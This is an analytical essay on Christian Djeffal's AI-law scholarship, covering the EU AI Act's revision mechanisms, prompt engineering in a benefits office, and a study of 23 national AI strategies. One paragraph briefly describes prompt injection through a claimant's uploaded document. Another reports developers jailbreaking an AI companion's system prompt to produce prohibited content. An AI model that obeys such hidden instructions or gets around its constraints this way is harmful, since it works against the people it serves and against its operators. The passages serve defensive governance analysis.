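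6. The provider documents the design and the results and, for most listed uses, certifies the system itself. The office assigns trained staff to it, and the provider monitors it after launch.

The planted errors would help with nominal review because they distinguish an official who agrees with a good system from one who would agree with any system. But Article 14 does not require this particular screen or test, and a provider could argue that a warning and an override button are enough.

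Much therefore depends on the standards, and the people who write them are not representative of the people the standards affect. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, point out that large multinationals supply most of the participants, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. Standards bodies also charge for access to their texts, although the EU Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. Who writes the standards matters particularly for Djeffal's argument, because the democratic authority he claims for statutes is much weaker if a committee of company engineers decides what the statute requires.

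### Is the Act reflexive?

Djeffal called the draft AI Act process-oriented, not reflexive, but several of its mechanisms resemble reflexive law in Teubner's sense. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, take measures against them, test the result and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The provider examines the risks itself and chooses most of the measures. But Article 9 gives the people affected no part in these decisions, unlike collective bargaining law, Teubner's model case. This lack of participation, which Djeffal criticized, is the best reason to call the Act only half reflexive.

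The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes resemble the experimentation clauses Djeffal recommended for public administration. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, where developers can test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. A developer who follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines for breaching the Act. The authorities must report each year on what they have learned and, where relevant, on possible changes to the Act.

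The Act left the details for general-purpose models to a code of practice. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes the code as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it, and more than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

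Article 112 requires the Commission to review the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year, and other parts of the Act every four years.

### Schrepel's objection

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel thinks these mechanisms achieve little. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he assesses eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria for adapting to change. About three quarters require some data collection on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel compares these laws to an immune system that detects pathogens but cannot produce antibodies. He would keep fundamental principles stable but let technical rules change quickly. He would also allow national authorities, technical bodies and civil society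 to trigger a review once harm passes a set threshold.

Some of Djeffal's criticism of the AI Act is too harsh. He writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, but Article 7(3) allows removal when a use no longer poses a significant risk. He wants technical thresholds that can change without a new statute, and Article 51(3) already lets the Commission adjust the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission's monopoly on proposing amendments comes largely from the EU treaties. His central point still holds, because Article 112(10) obliges the Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the Commission decides whether they are. A national authority that keeps seeing the same harm can report it but cannot force a review.

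Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the rules on general-purpose models, argues that the Act's history shows it can adapt. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and had no rules for models that could serve thousands of uses. His institute and others pointed this out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the negotiators gradually added rules for such models. This is a fair reply to people who think ChatGPT took everyone by surprise, but it does not answer Schrepel, because legislators can rewrite anything before they adopt a law. The institutions set up since then are better evidence that the Act can adapt. The Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks. The Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and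 Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Lewis and colleagues argue for regulatory learning on different grounds. Nobody yet knows which technical measures protect fundamental rights adequately, they argue, so the Act should serve first as a framework for finding out. They want authorities, companies and affected people to share what they learn, using the EU's existing open-data practices. This will be hard, since in Ireland alone they count ten bodies that supervise the regulated products and nine that protect fundamental rights. They show that the Act leaves room for learning, but it is too early to know how much anyone will learn.

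The 2026 amendments are the first real test, and they don't clearly support either side. They went from proposal to parliamentary approval in about seven months, so the EU can change the Act quickly. But the changes look more like ordinary politics than regulatory learning. Morgan Lewis links the delay to industry pressure and to doubts about whether the EU would publish supporting guidance in time, and nobody could have learned from enforcing most of the high-risk duties because they had not begun to apply.

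Faster revision would also cause problems. In *LLMs meet the AI Act*, Ugo Pagallo warns against revising the law too often and looks for ways to avoid amending it for every technical advance. This matters for law by design because engineers who spend two years building a requirement into a product need that requirement to stay roughly the same. Djeffal's preference for abstract criteria and procedural duties is a reasonable compromise, provided that the standards beneath them can change.

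### Reflexive prompt engineering

Organisations that use a language model often cannot retrain it, but they can instruct it through prompts. *Prompt engineering*, from the Bavarian research institute for digital transformation (bidt), describes a prompt as the text sent to the model, usually a question or task with some context, and a system prompt as an internal instruction that an application adds to shape the responses. In *Reflexive Prompt Engineering*, a 2025 paper for a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Djeffal argues that such instructions can embed legal and ethical considerations in a system without changing the underlying model. He presents this as a bridge between developing AI and deploying it, and cites empirical findings and existing practice in support. His framework has five components: prompt design, system selection, system configuration,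 performance evaluation and prompt management.

A housing-benefit office can serve as an illustration. An official decides each claim, and a language model drafts the letter explaining the decision. German law requires the letter to give the main factual and legal reasons. The office might apply the five components like this:

| Component | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Prompt design | Tells the model to use only the official's recorded reasons, write plainly and flag a missing reason instead of inventing one |
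| System selection | Chooses a model that writes good German and runs where the office may lawfully process claimants' data |
| System configuration | Limits which files the model can read and who can edit the system prompt |
| Performance evaluation | Runs old cases through the system, has lawyers check the reasons, and changes only the claimant's name to see whether the tone changes |
| Prompt management | Records each version of the prompt, names someone responsible for it and repeats the tests when the law or the model changes |

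Since the model does not assess the claim, the Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply even once they take effect, so the office's own care matters more. The framework is reflexive in the ordinary sense that people examine and revise their own instructions, which is fairly close to what Teubner wanted from organisations.

### How far instructions can secure compliance

An instruction in a prompt makes a lawful output more likely but does not guarantee it. If a letter from the benefits office lacks a correct notice telling claimants how to object, the time limit for objecting generally grows from one month to a year. The prompt could tell the model to include the notice, but an ordinary program that inserts a fixed text into every letter is more reliable. Where the law requires exact wording, the office should not leave it to a language model. Prompts are more useful for duties that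 can be met to varying degrees, such as explaining a decision in terms the claimant can follow.

People also have to notice when the instruction fails. In the benefits office, an official who knows housing-benefit law still has to read the letter. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that prompting cannot replace expertise in the subject or a critical reading of the output. Their principles for responsible prompting include recognising a model's limits and giving it only suitable tasks. These principles support Djeffal's decision to include system selection and evaluation in the framework.

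Research on prompts has not focused on these problems. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) counts 172 claims about how system prompts improve or worsen performance, but only six about using them to defend against prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions for the model in a text it will read, as a claimant could do in an uploaded document. The office would do better to restrict what the model can access than to rely on a sentence telling it to ignore hidden instructions.

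Prompt management may be the most important component for the law. A benefits office that cannot say which instructions produced a letter will struggle to explain an error months later. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examines how system prompts grow and change between releases, and treats "rot risk", the danger that they become outdated, as a software maintenance problem. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, still lists auditability, compliance and accountability among the open questions.

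People can also use prompts to break the law. *AISPA* (2026), which proposes auditing system prompts on users' behalf, reports that a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison for writing system prompts that bypassed an AI companion's ethical constraints to produce prohibited content for profit. It reads the ruling as placing legal responsibility on whoever controls the system prompt. This reasoning is attractive because it stops operators from blaming the model for following their instructions, though one criminal judgment from China does not settle liability in Europe.

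Users normally cannot see the system prompt. *AISPA* accepts that developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protection against attacks. A public office has fewer such reasons, because its instructions to a model may affect how it treats every claimant. Where publication would really help attackers, an independent body could inspect the prompt and its test results, as Djeffal suggests for the tax office's secret risk filter.

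## How governments plan to govern AI

Many governments published plans for AI years before they passed any law on it. These national AI strategies set out a country's aims for AI and the measures it plans to take. In 2019 Djeffal asked the governments to coordinate their strategies, and in 2022 he and two Munich colleagues, Markus Siewert and Stefan Wurster, compared 23 of them.

The comparison belongs to a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* from November 2022. Djeffal also wrote the introduction, together with Tim Büthe, Christoph Lütge, Sabine Maasen and Nora von Ingersleben-Seip. Only one of the five articles compares national strategies:

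- Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman argue that governments should above all regulate the dominant digital platforms, because those firms' practices become standards for everyone else.
- Sönke Ehret asked people in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom which of two algorithms they would ban, and found that both the risk to jobs and breaches of social norms affected their answers.
- Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster examine what governments plan to do about AI and how much responsibility they accept for its effects.
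- Graeme Auld, Ashley Casovan, Amanda Clarke and Benjamin Faveri describe how companies and civil society groups first used ethical standards to keep governments out, and later began to feed proposals into government rule-making.
- Seung-Hun Hong and three colleagues compare the rules for self-driving vehicles in South Korea and the United Kingdom, and develop an index of how flexible regulation is.

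### Explanations, ethics and uses

In their introduction, *Governing AI*, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022) doubt that "explainable AI" can do everything its supporters expect. Experts can often reconstruct how a system reached a result, but this is expensive and rarely done. Predicting the next result is harder, because a small change in the data may change the answer. And if a person had to follow every step before anyone used a recommendation, the system would lose the speed that made it useful. The introduction points out that most people don't understand their water supply either, but leave it to experts and expect someone to be held accountable for failures.

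Ehret's experiment gives this view some support. In four of the five countries, it found no significant difference between algorithms that anyone could understand and those that only experts could explain. But the comparison with water works less well for decisions about individuals, who need to know the reasons for a refusal in order to challenge it, as the Court of Justice recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

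The introduction also argues for treating ethics and governance together. Ethical principles can guide developers while the law is still developing, but most big companies had made only vague commitments, and start-ups were focused on survival. It therefore calls for concrete rules for particular uses, with binding law for critical decisions and codes of ethics for the rest.

They also discuss "system effects", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis, which add to the problem of nominal human review. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the United States required double hulls on new tankers using its ports. Captains relied on the extra protection to sail faster and take more chances, which cancelled most of the expected benefit. Officials who work with a decision-support system may also take more risks, because they assume the computer has made mistakes less likely. Planting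 wrong recommendations would show whether officials still check the output, but not whether their office has begun to attempt riskier things. The introduction doesn't measure the effect in AI systems, so for now this is a plausible warning.

One proposal in Christian Djeffal's work on AI law is to regulate what people do with AI instead of the technology. Strict limits on medical data protect patients from insurers and employers, but they also slow research into rare diseases. A government could loosen those limits and forbid insurers to reject people on health grounds. This would work well where abuse is easy to detect, but badly in hiring, because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason.

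The suggestion also fits poorly with Djeffal's other work. According to the introduction, steering the technology is not the primary goal of governance, but he has long argued that law should help steer it. The essay has five authors, so it is poor evidence that he changed his mind. Generative AI has since made it harder to regulate only uses, because one model can have so many. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI's distinctive risks call for some new policies and for regulatory targets across the wider AI ecosystem.

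The introduction, which dates from 4 November 2022, described AI as able to handle only well-specified tasks and reported Nitzberg and Zysman's view that it was too early to worry about governing human-level AI. ChatGPT appeared later that month, and general-purpose models now do long, open-ended work in many fields. The first international initiatives on generative AI soon followed, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the UK's AI Safety Summit, which Ulnicane (2025) examines in *Governance fix?*.

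### Four types of state

In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) classify governments along two dimensions. One is how strongly the state intervenes. The other is whether it mainly wants to stimulate AI or to control its risks. Together they produce four types:

| Type | Intervention | Main aim | Expected measures | Germany | United States |
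|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurial | Strong | Stimulate | Public investment, government strategies, networks, public outreach | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Market-oriented | Weak | Stimulate | Financial incentives, certificates and labels; few laws, little public investment | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Regulatory | Strong | Control | Laws, new institutions, data collection and monitoring; few networks | 0.63 | 0.38 |
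| Self-regulation-promoting | Weak | Control | Networks, certificates and labels; few laws, strategies or institutions, little public investment | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The entrepreneurial type comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who described the state as a lead investor that takes risks early and draws private firms in. All four are ideal types, simplified models that no real government matches completely. A government can resemble several at once.

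Djeffal and his co-authors studied the members of the EU, the OECD and the G20 that had an official, comprehensive AI strategy by the end of 2020. These were 22 countries and the EU itself. With trained assistants, they recorded every planned measure and sorted it by policy instrument, which is any means by which a government pursues a policy aim. They used nine categories, and one measure could fall into several. They found 1,829 measures, or about 80 per strategy, though China's strategy contained 219 instruments and Austria's ten. Public investment was by far the largest category, with 816 instruments, compared with 158 laws and other direct regulations.

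The authors used fuzzy sets to compare each strategy with the four types. A country can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, rather than only being in or out. Here the degree shows how closely the country's mix of instruments fits the mix expected for a type. A score of 0.85 or more shows a very strong resemblance, 0.70 to 0.84 a strong one, 0.55 to 0.69 a weak but stable one, and 0.51 to 0.54 an unstable one. A score below 0.5 means the strategy does not fit the type. A strategy's four scores need not add up to 1.

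Germany scored 0.75 for the entrepreneurial state, a strong resemblance, and 0.63 for the regulatory state, a weaker one. Its other two scores were below 0.5. The German government thus planned to invest in AI and to control it. Its strategy contained many measures to set up formal institutions, and such measures count towards the regulatory type.

The United States has the opposite profile. It weakly resembles the market-oriented state (0.58) and the self-regulation-promoting state (0.57), and resembles neither of the interventionist types. Much of the American strategy consisted of non-binding guidelines, which count against the self-regulation type, and data collection, which counts towards the regulatory type. This may be why the American scores are less clear-cut than Germany's.

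### Promoting and regulating at once

Ten of the 23 strategies, including those of Germany, China, the Netherlands and South Korea, combine the entrepreneurial and regulatory types. Seven, including those of the United States, Russia, France and Sweden, combine the market-oriented and self-regulation-promoting types. (The article's text gives six, but its table of scores shows seven.) Djeffal and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between active and passive states. On this evidence, governments can promote AI and regulate it at the same time.

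The active group is fairly robust, since nine of the ten strategies score at least 0.55 on both types. The passive group is much less robust, since four of its seven members have only an unstable resemblance to the market-oriented state. The two passive types also overlap partly by definition, because both expect few laws, little public investment and many certificates.

A strategy's length also seems to affect its scores. To fit a type, a strategy mainly needs above-average numbers of certain instruments, which a short document can hardly reach. Public investment is especially prominent in Austria's strategy, yet the country scores 0.03 as an entrepreneurial state. Direct regulation is unusually prominent in France's, yet France scores 0.33 as a regulatory state and 0.65 on self-regulation. France's strategy has only 21 instruments and Austria's ten, so a "passive" classification may partly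 reflect how short a strategy is.

Another problem is that the coding records the form of each measure, while the types differ by purpose. For example, immigration laws meant to attract skilled workers count as direct regulation. Such a law promotes AI but raises a country's regulatory score, so some of the apparent balance between promotion and control may result from how the measures were categorized. The general conclusion is still plausible, because governments can fund research and restrict dangerous uses at the same time, but the numbers make it look more precise than it is.

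### Who takes responsibility?

The study also examines how far governments accept responsibility for the social effects of AI, comparing two established approaches. In technology assessment (TA), experts study a technology's likely consequences and leave the response to the ordinary political process. The United States created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and many other OECD countries set up similar bodies. Critics objected that TA was too passive and gave the people affected no voice. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) addresses these criticisms by bringing values and affected people into research, development and use from the start.

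The paper defines RRI by four elements: specific action, protection of rights and interests, participation by those affected, and "proactiveness", which means using the technology itself to achieve a social value. China's planned early-warning programmes for pollution are an example of proactiveness. This element is close to Djeffal's long-standing argument that law should push AI towards public aims.

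Of the 1,829 measures, 400 (21.9%) refer to responsibility, 311 in the form of responsible research and innovation (RRI) and 89 in the form of technology assessment (TA). The share is 42.9% in Lithuania's strategy. It is also high in the strategies of Germany and the Nordic countries except Sweden, but below average in those of Russia, Japan and Hungary. The authors infer that governments take participation and proactive measures seriously.

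Their figures do not support this. Only 130 measures are proactive, so at least 181 of the 311 RRI measures lack an element the definition requires. Participation is even rarer, averaging 4.7% of measures, and is almost absent from the strategies of China, Estonia, Japan, Russia and Sweden. The coders must have applied a looser test than the definition, perhaps whether a measure went beyond raising an issue. The count does show that governments promised specific action on responsibility more often than they merely raised a concern.

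The authors expected market-oriented states to neglect responsibility and more active states to accept it. The entrepreneurial and regulatory types did correlate with more responsibility measures, but probably because those strategies were longer. When the measures were counted as a share of each strategy, only one significant link remained, between the entrepreneurial type and proactive measures. The authors conclude that responsibility cuts across the types. They are right to interpret the correlations cautiously, because with 23 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate link.

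### From strategies to policy

Djeffal and his co-authors concede several limits. They counted measures without considering the money or commitment behind each, so a hackathon counts as much as a supercomputer. They studied plans, not what governments did afterwards. They accept that a strategy shows how a government sees itself, and that American practice might look very different from the American strategy. They also call for including more countries from the Global South, because their sample has none from Africa or Latin America.

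Federal countries are another difficulty, which the authors do not discuss. *AI Federalism* (2021) shows that German states have their own AI strategies, often linked to local industries such as car-making in Baden-Württemberg and finance in Hesse, but Germany's scores do not cover these state strategies.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) code a wider sample of 74 national strategies, including African ones.

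Sixty-eight of them commit to ethical AI, but only 23 include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without acting on it. In *Beyond the regulatory state?*, Ulnicane finds a similar neglect of public participation in OECD documents on generative AI. Both results fit the low participation figures of 2022 better than the optimistic reading of those figures. But Faveri and Bhasin record only whether a theme appears, so their method gives even less information about the weight of each measure.

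In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers score the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes. Germany and South Korea again fall into one group, and Austria, Sweden and the United States into another. France has moved from the American group to the German one, and China now appears with India and Japan. The partial agreement is reassuring because the methods are so different. Antoine and Chalmers add that a country's place depends on the document chosen. They used the American Action Plan of 2025 and say the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere.

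An AI strategy may reveal little about coming laws. The EU's strategy scored only 0.51 on the regulatory type, yet the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than four months after the study's data collection ended. The Act also makes the national scores harder to interpret, because it binds Sweden (0.18 on the regulatory type) as much as Malta (0.80).

The EU's score of 0.20 as an entrepreneurial state has proved more accurate. According to *State roles in platform governance*, the EU's weakness as a producer of AI infrastructure has made it more dependent on large technology companies, especially for cloud computing. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024), in *Governments Must Shape AI Future*, argue that governments must design systems and shape markets as well as regulate. Some governments are beginning to do this. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Economic Security Project, 2025) describes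 public efforts to build computing infrastructure, datasets and models.

American policy has changed direction more than once. President Biden's 2023 executive order set new safety standards and launched programmes across the federal government, as Gasser (2024) explains in *Governing AI With Intelligence*. The order was much more interventionist than the strategy in the 2022 study. In September 2026 the Trump administration and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

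The accord is close to a textbook case of the self-regulation-promoting state. The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The American scores from 2020 therefore describe US policy in 2026 quite well, although they would have described the policy of 2023 poorly. They may soon become inaccurate again, since the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
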